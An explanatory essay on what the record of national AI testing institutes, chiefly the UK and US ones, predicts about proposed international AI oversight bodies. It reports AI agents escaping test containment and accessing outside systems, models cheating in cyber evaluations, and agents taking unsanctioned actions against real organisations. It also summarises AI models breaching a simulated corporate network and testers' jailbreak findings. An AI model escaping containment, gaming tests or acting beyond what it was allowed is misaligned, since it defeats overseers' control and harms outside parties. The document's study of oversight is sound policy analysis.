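# How far the record of national AI institutes predicts the performance of intergovernmental technical bodies

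## National AI institutes and the international bodies now proposed

Since 2023 several governments have set up public institutes that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States run the best known. In autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and into outside organisations' computers, heads of government and several hundred scientists called for an international body to do related work. The national institutes are the closest precedent for such a body, but an imperfect one, because each is backed by a state.

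### Frontier models and the institutes that test them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. The best chess program in the world is not a frontier model because it does only one thing, and a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier models.

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. Typically the developer keeps the model on its own machines and gives outside testers remote access to a near-final version. The testers set it tasks in fields where misuse would be dangerous, such as hacking or biology, and try to get around the safeguards meant to make it refuse harmful requests. They then report to the developer, which decides whether to change anything before release.

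But the danger can start before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government statistics portal, though a later review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that these incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached any customer. A check just before release comes too late to prevent such harm, so some current proposals concern how developers confine a model during development.

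A national AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The British government turned a taskforce in its science and technology department into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, and the Trump administration renamed that AI institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France have counterparts. South Korea's is in a state research institute for electronics, Singapore's is in a university, and France's answers partly to the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security.

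Most of these institutes are not regulators, and they cannot block a release or order a company to hand over a model. A British government announcement of 30 November 2026 illustrates their relationship with companies. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham "asked" the AI companies to be transparent and was "offering" them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which has enforcement powers over developers but belongs to the European Commission rather than to a single state.

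### Three jobs for a body of states

An intergovernmental technical body is an organisation that several states create to assess, measure or inspect a technology, with its own secretariat and a governing board of states. Assessing, measuring and inspecting are different jobs, and people who call for "an international body for AI" do not always say which they want.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research but runs no experiments of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to read and evaluate the research, and governments then approve the summary line by line. AI already has a similar body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

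Another job is to agree on standards and methods of measurement. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris, has done this for physical units since 1875. It helps national laboratories compare their results, so that a kilogram is the same in every country. The equivalent for AI might be a common way to measure how well a model can hack, or a common rule for keeping a model off the internet during testing.

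The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states have declared their nuclear material truthfully. Its right to enter comes from agreements that each state signs with the agency. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspection only at sites they volunteer. This limit matters for AI because the sites most worth inspecting are in the most powerful states.

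A panel that assesses research needs good scientists, access to the evidence and a reputation for fairness. It does not need legal power over companies, although much of the evidence about frontier models, unlike evidence about the climate, is held by the companies that built them. A standard-setter needs people who have tested models and access to enough models to find out whether a method works, but it does not need to see every model before release. An inspectorate needs a right of entry, staff whom both the company and its government will trust with secrets, and a way to respond if a company refuses. The experience of the national institutes may therefore be a good guide to only some of these jobs.

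### What a state gives its institute

Four features separate the national institutes from most bodies that states could create together.

Domestic jurisdiction is a state's legal power over companies and people on its territory. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. No international body could have issued that directive, and most national institutes could not have either, because the power belongs to the state.

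A security clearance is a state's decision that a named person may see secret information up to a given level. Cleared staff can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon, for example, comes close to something the state keeps secret. A classified partnership is a standing arrangement through which an institute shares secret information, experts or test sites with defence or intelligence agencies. Because clearances are granted to individuals, an institute could have cleared staff without having much of a partnership.

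The last feature is an institute's closeness to the AI companies in its own country whose models it tests. Closeness makes informal contact and recruitment easier, and a company usually has reasons to stay on good terms with its own government.

National institutes have these features to very different degrees. Business Standard calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. AISI is in the same city as Google DeepMind's headquarters, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies under American law.

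### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched a joint statement of about a page. The version on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 signatories that day, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. When the Dutch government published the statement a day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

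The signatories want companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

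The word "explore" commits the leaders to little, and they left much undecided. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and gives no figure for any threshold. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), which suggests a body with inspectors. But "enable verification" could equally mean a body that develops methods for others to use. These would be very different organisations, and the leaders have not chosen between them. Convening states when a model crosses a threshold is a political task, but somebody would have to measure the model first.

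The countries that had not signed matter at least as much as those that had. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among them, and almost all the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. China's government, however, does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and in July Xi Jinping urged international cooperation and said that no single country should dominate AI.

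Three weeks later, on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries made a narrower request in an open letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. According to CNA, the scientists want an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. They also want developers to keep frontier models air-gapped (physically cut off from outside networks) at first and under independent oversight.

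This is mostly standard-setting, with record-keeping added. A body could do much of it from an office. The registry is the hard part, because companies are reluctant to report their own failures and the scientists argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. Some government would have to make reporting compulsory.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He holds that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. The signatories partly agree with him about the incidents, conceding that some of the breaches came from "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If bad engineering was the cause, a containment standard is a natural remedy, but writing one may not require a new international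 body. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the bloc's own AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

Britain has proposed the "Manchester Compact", an agreement that Andy Burnham hopes to reach during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November he set out four guardrails: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The leaders' summit will take place in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

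Under Burnham's guardrails, which do not include a new organisation, AISI is to publish proposed international standards for discussion. Burnham has also offered to open the institute's capabilities to other countries, so for now a national institute would do much of the technical work behind an international agreement. His case for acting quickly rests on a letter from AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

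Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the British government also intends to seek this agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation at home. AISI is therefore unlikely to gain new legal powers over developers from such a law in the meantime. Politico's reporting, relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, suggests that few people know what form the compact will take and that Burnham will probably avoid any substantive move when he takes over the presidency from Donald Trump in Miami in December. One senior figure close to the discussions spoke of something like a coalition of the willing.

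Other efforts are at an even earlier stage. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, Hungary's technology minister urged the EU on 1 December to initiate an international agreement, and Hungary had already proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that build advanced models. The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, ahead of a wider dialogue in May 2027.

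The most practical advice on design comes from a former chief of staff of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, writing in IPS Journal. She argues that governments should decide what the body has to do and then give it the staff and money, as they did with the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. She also thinks it needs an independent technical arm, modelled on the country assessments under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. States approve those by "consensus minus one", so a single objecting country cannot block a finding. Her main worry is who the members would be. In her view, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision works because its members are officials with roughly the same mandate at home, and AI has no such group. The staff of the national institutes are perhaps the nearest equivalent, but most of them have no supervisory role.

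### The American objection

The day after the leaders' statement appeared, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News, *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were due at the Security Council a day later to ask for what Roytburg (2026) called "close to the opposite" in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

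Trump argued partly that the people who warn about AI are the people who warned about global warming, which doesn't settle whether they are right. His other arguments deserve more attention. He expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution and does not want to stifle its growth. He believes that the United States leads China and that whoever wins in AI wins outright, so in his view a rule that slowed American companies more than Chinese ones would do great harm. He has also said that the Justice Department could monitor the technology if necessary, according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*. A government with legal power over most of the leading developers has less need of an international inspectorate than a government with none. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology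 you do not understand." That is an argument against regulating hastily, but it supports having a body that assesses or measures the technology.

The administration's alternative is a voluntary accord that six large technology companies signed in late September. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the companies hire their own auditors, but it does set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of the international proposals has yet set a deadline for a named company.

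American caution extends to allies. In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. According to Business Standard, it wanted to make sure the models were secure before partners received them. The administration lifted the block on 11 October. If Washington can hesitate over testers from one of its closest allies, it would be much more reluctant to accept an inspectorate whose governing board included China.

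The objection applies more strongly to inspection than to the other two jobs. Scientists can assess published research without the US government's consent, and states can agree on a method of measurement that American companies later adopt because it is useful, but nobody can inspect an American laboratory against the American government's will. Even where a body can proceed without the United States, it may achieve little. According to the IPS Journal article, the OECD's agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled after Trump withdrew from it.

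A new body would therefore probably begin without legal power over developers, its own security-cleared staff or partners for classified work, or AI companies that regard it as their home government's institute. Some of the national institutes' achievements must have depended on these advantages, though perhaps not all. What can we learn from their record about a body that lacks these advantages?

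## What the national institutes have done

Whether the national institutes have done well depends on how success is measured. The easiest thing to measure is access, which includes how many developers let an institute test their models, how early, and with which restrictions. But an institute could have access to every new model without its tests leading to any safety improvements.

The flaws an institute finds are closer to what governments are paying for. These are usually ways around a model's safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer nearly any harmful request it would normally refuse. Finding a flaw does little good unless the developer fixes it, so a better measure is what developers changed after a test. That is harder to observe, because often only the developer knows what it changed and why. It is even harder to establish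 that an institute's results influenced a release by leading the company to delay the model, restrict who could use it or add safeguards.

Published findings can help even if the developer does nothing, because everyone else learns of the problem. A good testing tool can stay useful long after any single result is out of date. An international panel that assesses research could succeed through its publications alone, while a standard-setter would care most about whether others use its methods.

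### The UK institute

Most of the public information concerns AISI. Beaumont (2025), then its director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 advanced models. The annual report of AISI's parent department (DSIT, 2026) gives the same figure. AISI has since published results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and several others, so the total must now be higher.

According to AISI, its technical team grew from more than 30 researchers in May 2024 to over 100 technical staff by October 2026. The government has set aside £240 million for the institute in a research budget that runs for four years from April 2026, or £60 million a year. In October 2026 it promised AISI another £120 million, and £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.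 If the extra money for AISI covers the same four years, the institute will have about £90 million a year.

AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT. The agreements are voluntary, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that Washington's hold on early access in the autumn lasted 17 days. Still, AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, three months after it opened. According to its list of publications, the models it has seen early include an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 a year later.

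Beaumont writes that AISI's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new universal jailbreaks, and that an exercise with the security company Grey Swan, in which testers attacked AI agents, found 62,000. These numbers can't be added together. The larger one probably counts successful attacks, many of which would exploit the same weakness, while the smaller one seems to count separate weaknesses. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises its first two years of testing, says that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Finding a flaw is therefore not in itself a sign of unusual skill.

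Beaumont says that the work led to "concrete mitigations" by developers, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits AISI with helping companies to fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used. OpenAI and Anthropic described the collaboration in their own posts in September 2025. These posts give the claims some support, though both companies benefit from being seen to accept outside scrutiny.

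AISI's research goes well beyond testing new models. It published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on how AI systems persuade people. It has also tested open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. In the summer of 2026 it found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Nobody needs a developer's permission to test an open-weight model, so an intergovernmental body could do this part of AISI's work from its first day, if it had the staff.

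The same is true of software. AISI gives away Inspect, a program for running tests on AI models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. This may be the most encouraging part of the record for a future standard-setter, because other testers adopted Inspect for its usefulness, without a government ordering them to.

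### The Zero Energy test

AISI tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that people or AI models can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

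Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network in three separately administered parts (corporate, management and research), with signed or encrypted internal traffic and software on its machines to detect attacks. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it. AISI deliberately put a weakness in The Last Ones but planted no way into Zero Energy, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to a second-hand account in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

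Each model started on a single machine with a connection to the network but no password for any of the company's accounts. It had to recover the scrambled copy that Windows keeps of the research section's administrator password, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave the models only this goal. They worked much as a human security researcher would, guessing how a service worked, designing an experiment to check the guess, and building or repairing tools when they had none that fitted. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

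GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, the figure reported in headlines. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time.

AISI's technical report lists many reasons for caution. The institute ran the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public versions. The network had no security team to notice an intruder and respond. One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also made a mistake in setting up a router, which let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking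 into the computers on the outside. The models still had to do the rest, but the mistake made the test somewhat easier than its designers had intended.

AISI, however, treats these results as a minimum because it thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve on them. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks unaided.

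This was a success by most of the measures above. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and the institute tested it between 10 and 13 November. The prime minister received the findings before his speech of 30 November, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, and the public received them the day after the speech. Based on the findings, the NCSC told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that they should install security updates within hours.

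It is less clear whether AISI influenced the release. OpenAI put the model on sale in mid-November, within days of the test. TRT Haber reports that the company said the released version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and required an additional security review for anyone wanting wider access. AISI may be partly responsible for these restrictions, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to impose them, because it places both Astra models at the critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework.

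Two features of this case matter for an international body. First, AISI got access to an American company's unreleased model without any legal power over that company, so British jurisdiction cannot explain the access. The link with the NCSC clearly helped, though, with both the design and the warning that followed. Second, the test took five months to develop, and the first Astra model to take it could beat it. If a standard-setter needed years to agree on a test, the test would be obsolete by the time it was adopted.

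### The US centre

CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. The companies supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The new agreements allow tests in classified environments.

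CAISI's 40 evaluations do not show that it has done more than AISI, which counts 30 models, because one model can go through several evaluations. Without figures for CAISI's staff or budget, nobody can say whether 40 is a lot for its size. The centre is also under limits on what it publishes, so outsiders know less about what its evaluations found than about how many there were.

At least some of its work, like AISI's, was on models from foreign companies. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it worse at hacking than the leading American closed models.

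### The smaller institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that governments have set up organisations like AISI in ten other countries. However, the announcement they link to is about governments agreeing to launch an international network. Joining a network is much easier than building a team that can test a frontier model. Australia and India do have institutes, and India's is a network of universities and research centres. Kenya takes part in the international network, but it is unclear whether it has an institute that tests models.

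These countries' known work is mostly cooperation. AISI announced partnerships with Inria, a French state research institute, in February 2024 and with the Canadian institute that May. In May 2026 it agreed with the Australian institute to share research findings and work on good practice in testing, and some of the others have joined AISI in test exercises. This work is useful and close to what an international standard-setter would do, but it isn't the same as getting an unreleased model from a developer and finding something wrong with it.

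The table compares the ten countries. The second column records whether a leading developer is in the country. "Unknown" means there is no clear public information either way, and "not publicly known" in the last column does not rule out a confidential test.

| Country | Domestic jurisdiction over a leading developer | Security clearances | Classified partnership | Closeness to home-country developers | Tests of unreleased models |
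|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Partial: Google DeepMind is in London but has an American owner | Probable; number unknown | Yes | Research partnership with Google DeepMind | Yes |
| United States | Yes, over most of them | Probable; number unknown | Yes | Agreements with five developers | Yes |
| Japan | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not publicly known |
| South Korea | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not publicly known |
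| Singapore | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not publicly known |
| Canada | No; Cohere is a smaller developer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not publicly known |
| France | No; Mistral AI is a smaller developer | Unknown | Possible, through the prime minister's defence secretariat | Unknown | Not publicly known |
| Australia | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not publicly known |
| India | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not publicly known |
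| Kenya | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not publicly known |

The national institutes' record on pre-deployment testing comes from just two of them. These two also have the most distinctly national features, and AISI, at least, is well funded.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

AISI, the oldest of these institutes, is three years old, and the models it tests have changed so much in that time that conclusions about them soon go out of date. In December 2025 the British government reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By the following summer, AI agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

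Most of the evidence also comes from the institutes themselves or from the governments that fund them. Outside assessments tend to rely on the same sources. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective" and say that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities, but they cite DSIT's annual report for that number. DSIT has no indicator that would show whether the institute works. The achievement it names for AISI is publishing a report, and the only indicator it tracks under AISI's heading, "technology you can trust", is the share of adults who say they have come across harmful content online.

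The claims may still be true. AISI has published methods and results that other researchers can criticise, and it was open about the router error in Zero Energy and the incident in the summer. But an institute that depends on ministers for its budget and on companies for access has little reason to publicise tests that found nothing or advice that a company ignored.

Some of the record is also secret. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that the trends report gives aggregated results. The institute has good reasons for this, since a list of each model's weaknesses would help attackers and annoy the companies that gave it access. But outsiders therefore can't see which developer had which flaw, or how long it took to fix. Secrecy may hide successes as easily as failures, so it isn't enough reason to rate the institutes lower.

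The test results are uncertain too. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing power the testers let it use, so two institutes could test the same model honestly and reach different conclusions. This makes existing results harder to compare, but it is also an argument for international measurement standards.

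The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with what developers would have fixed without the institutes. Developers employ their own testers and hire outside firms, and they have commercial reasons to fix a flaw that might embarrass them. If AISI reports a jailbreak and the company closes it a week later, the company might have found it anyway, perhaps a month later or only after somebody had used it. Comparing developers that give access with those that refuse wouldn't settle this, because a company that invites outside testers is probably more careful in other ways too. Dated records from the developers would be more useful, because they could show whether a company already knew about a flaw when the institute reported it and whether it had planned to release the model without a fix.

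## How to reason from one kind of institution to another

Even if AISI were proven to have made dozens of releases safer, a government deciding whether to pay for an international body would still not know whether the same methods would work there.

Transporting a finding means applying it to a different kind of case from those in which it was observed. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) distinguishes this from ordinary generalising. A pollster who questions 1,000 Norwegian voters generalises when she predicts a Norwegian election, because her sample comes from the voters she is making a prediction about. If she used the same answers to predict a Swedish election, she would be transporting them. No national institute is an intergovernmental body, so applying findings about one to the other always means transporting them.

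Applying findings to a different kind of case is usually harder than generalising them to more cases of the same kind, and researchers rarely discuss either in depth. Findley and colleagues checked more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals. About 65% touched on whether their results would apply elsewhere, but very few had a section on it.

### From Los Angeles to New York

In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when a result from one population can be applied to another. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures how a treatment affects people of each age. Doctors in New York, where people in the example are older on average, want to know what the treatment would do there. If age changes the response, the average result from Los Angeles would be wrong for New York. But if people of the same age respond in the same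 way in both cities, the doctors don't need to repeat the trial. They can weight the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

The same calculation works for institutions, with their features in place of age:

P*(success) = Σ P(success | z) P*(z)

The asterisk marks the group the forecaster wants to predict, here intergovernmental technical bodies. P*(success) is the probability that such a body succeeds, by the forecaster's chosen measure. The letter z stands for a body's set of features. One possible set is security clearances and a classified partnership, with no jurisdiction over a developer and no home-country developers. P(success | z) is the success rate among national institutes with exactly set z (the vertical bar means "given"). P*(z) is the probability that an intergovernmental body will have that set. The forecaster multiplies these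 two numbers for every possible set, and the Σ means adding up the results.

An example with a single feature shows why this matters. Like all the probabilities in this section, the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose institutes with developers in their home country succeed with probability 0.8, those without succeed with probability 0.3, and half of the national institutes have such developers. The national success rate is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. An intergovernmental body has no home country, so the weights become 0 and 1, and its predicted success rate is 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Using the national average instead would overstate the body's chance of success by nearly a factor of two.

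The formula can also be used to estimate the value of a replacement for home-country developers. If the founders thought they had a 40% chance of negotiating one that was equally good, the prediction would rise to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5.

### Equal features, equal chances

This reasoning depends on an assumption that *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) calls conditional exchangeability, which means that cases with the same features have the same prospects, whichever group they belong to. Here, it requires that a national institute and an intergovernmental body do equally well if they have the same legal power, clearances, partnerships and closeness to developers.

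This is a strong assumption. An intergovernmental body has a board of states that may disagree about what to test or publish, and it may have to recruit from many countries even if that means passing over the best candidate. If these differences affect success, the forecaster has to include them in z.

The forecaster also has to pick the features that actually affect performance. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers haven't recorded age, which affects how people respond to the treatment. They have recorded only language skills, which go with age but have no effect on the response. A New Yorker may be much older or younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same language score, and so respond differently. Closeness to developers could mislead in the same way. A forecaster can easily record whether an institute is in the same city as a company's headquarters, but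 performance probably depends on whether the company's engineers trust the testers. An international body could rent an office in San Francisco without gaining that trust.

Differences in funding raise a similar problem. Pearl and Bareinboim's own formula has an extra term, do(x), which means that somebody assigned the treatment instead of observing who took it. Nobody has run a randomised trial of AI institutes. Governments created them where they wanted to, and AISI has both a large budget and a developer nearby. Part of a gap between 0.8 and 0.3 might therefore come from money, in which case a well-funded international body would do better than 0.3.

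Pearl and Bareinboim also show that the simple formula fails when the treatment changes z, as a drug might change a patient's cholesterol. Some features of an institute could change in this way. A company may sign an agreement with testers because their earlier work was good, so closeness to companies can result from success as well as cause it. A new body that starts without such relationships could gain them through good work, and a forecast based only on its features at founding would then be too pessimistic.

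Findley and colleagues list six dimensions on which cases can differ: mechanisms, settings, treatments, outcomes, units (here, the institutions) and time. The treatment changes if a national institute tests models with the developer's consent and an international inspectorate inspects without it. The outcome changes if success for the institute means finding a jailbreak, while success for the inspectorate means convincing a suspicious government that a company has kept its promises. Findley and colleagues also warn that a finding might hold when one dimension changes but not when two change at once.

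Time may be the most difficult of these for AI. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that when a subject changes quickly, old findings can become a large source of error even if they were correct at the time. He was writing about the internet's effects on politics, but the argument fits AI at least as well. A body that opened in 2028 would be dealing with that year's models, using methods shown to work on much weaker ones.

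### When every observed body has the feature

In the example above, half of the institutes had no home-country developers, and the 0.3 came from them. Now suppose that all ten national institutes have such developers and that eight succeed, a rate of 0.8. The formula requires the success rate without developers, but the record includes no institutes without them. Such bodies might succeed just as often or always fail, and the national record would be the same either way. The prediction for an international body could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. Another hundred institutes with home-country developers would make the 0.8 more precise, but the success rate without such developers would still be unknown.

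Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which means that every kind of case in the target group had some chance of appearing in the study. Degtiar and Rose describe a doctor who relies on a cancer trial that may have included no African Americans. If it included none, she cannot find out how the drug affects them by reweighting the patients who were in the trial.

Better records wouldn't solve this. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) defines a study's "transportable population" as the part of the target group that could have ended up in the sample. Measuring the feature that kept the others out doesn't change who belongs to that population. But the gap is at least visible in advance. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) notes that researchers can look for it using summary data and what they know about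 how each study chose its cases.

National institutes differ from intergovernmental bodies by definition because each belongs to a single state. Degtiar and Rose explain that researchers can't adjust for a feature that separates two groups completely. If a study includes only teaching hospitals and its findings will be applied only to community clinics, researchers can't adjust for type of hospital. They can, however, break it down into features that vary within the study, such as staff numbers or equipment. Splitting "national" into jurisdiction, clearances, partnerships and closeness is an attempt to do the same. It works only if each feature is missing from some national institutes and the four together account for everything that matters about being national.

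The existing record falls well short of that. Four yes-or-no features make 16 possible combinations, and the features can interact, since a clearance is little use to someone whose institute has no access to secrets. The British and American institutes, the only two known to have tested unreleased models, can cover at most two of the 16 combinations. Several smaller institutes seem to lack some of the features, but they can't count as failures because the public doesn't know whether they have tried to test unreleased models.

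*Transportability without positivity* (2023) criticizes two common ways of handling a gap like this. One is to narrow the target and make predictions only for bodies like those already observed. A forecaster could then say how an international body would do if it had home-country developers, but governments are asking about one that doesn't. The other is to leave the feature out of z. In the example, the prediction would then be 0.8, but this assumes that home-country developers make little or no difference, which is the point in dispute. The paper proposes using statistics where there are cases and a simulation, built on outside knowledge, where there are none. For institutions, that knowledge would have to come from understanding how each feature helps, and from other agencies that had to manage without that feature.

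### How a feature helps

In *Evidence alone is not enough*, Hardie and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) ask how to get from "it worked there" to "it will work here" in social policy. For example, smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, so California introduced them quickly and widely. California then had to hire many less experienced teachers and take rooms away from other activities, and the policy failed. Small classes had needed enough good teachers and spare rooms, which nobody had thought of as part of the policy.

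An international testing body might run into California's problem. Few people can find new ways around a frontier model's safeguards. If the body recruited them from the national institutes, it could weaken the institutes and gain less than they lost.

Hardie and Cartwright's other main example is a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave poor mothers food, or money for food, and taught them how to use it. Children's nutrition improved there, but the same programme did nothing in Bangladesh. In Tamil Nadu the mother decided who in the family ate what, but in Bangladesh the mother-in-law did, and she hadn't been to the classes. "Give the food to whoever runs the household" would have been the right description of what worked in both places, rather than "give the food to the mother".

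AISI's early access to models can also be described narrowly or generally. The narrow description, "developers give their models to the British government's institute", does not help predict whether another body would get access. The general one, "developers give their models to testers who can find flaws the company missed, and who will keep the results confidential", might also fit an international body. It could still be wrong, since companies may also want the goodwill of a friendly government, but others can check whether it holds outside Britain.

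*Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025) gives a more detailed method, which is to draw a diagram of every step from the policy to the result and ask what each step needs and what could stop it. Its example is a tax on sugary drinks. For higher prices to reduce sales, shoppers must notice the rise and mind it more than they like the drink. But the tax can also work by reminding shoppers of the government's health warnings, in which case they must care about their health and link the price to the warnings. The same step can therefore depend on different conditions, and if one condition is missing, an adequate substitute may be enough.

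A company may give testers access to an unreleased model because the law compels it, which requires jurisdiction over the company, or because the tests are useful to it, which requires skilled testers and confidentiality. The UK's AISI has tested American models without such jurisdiction, so jurisdiction isn't always necessary, though the American government's tolerance may be.

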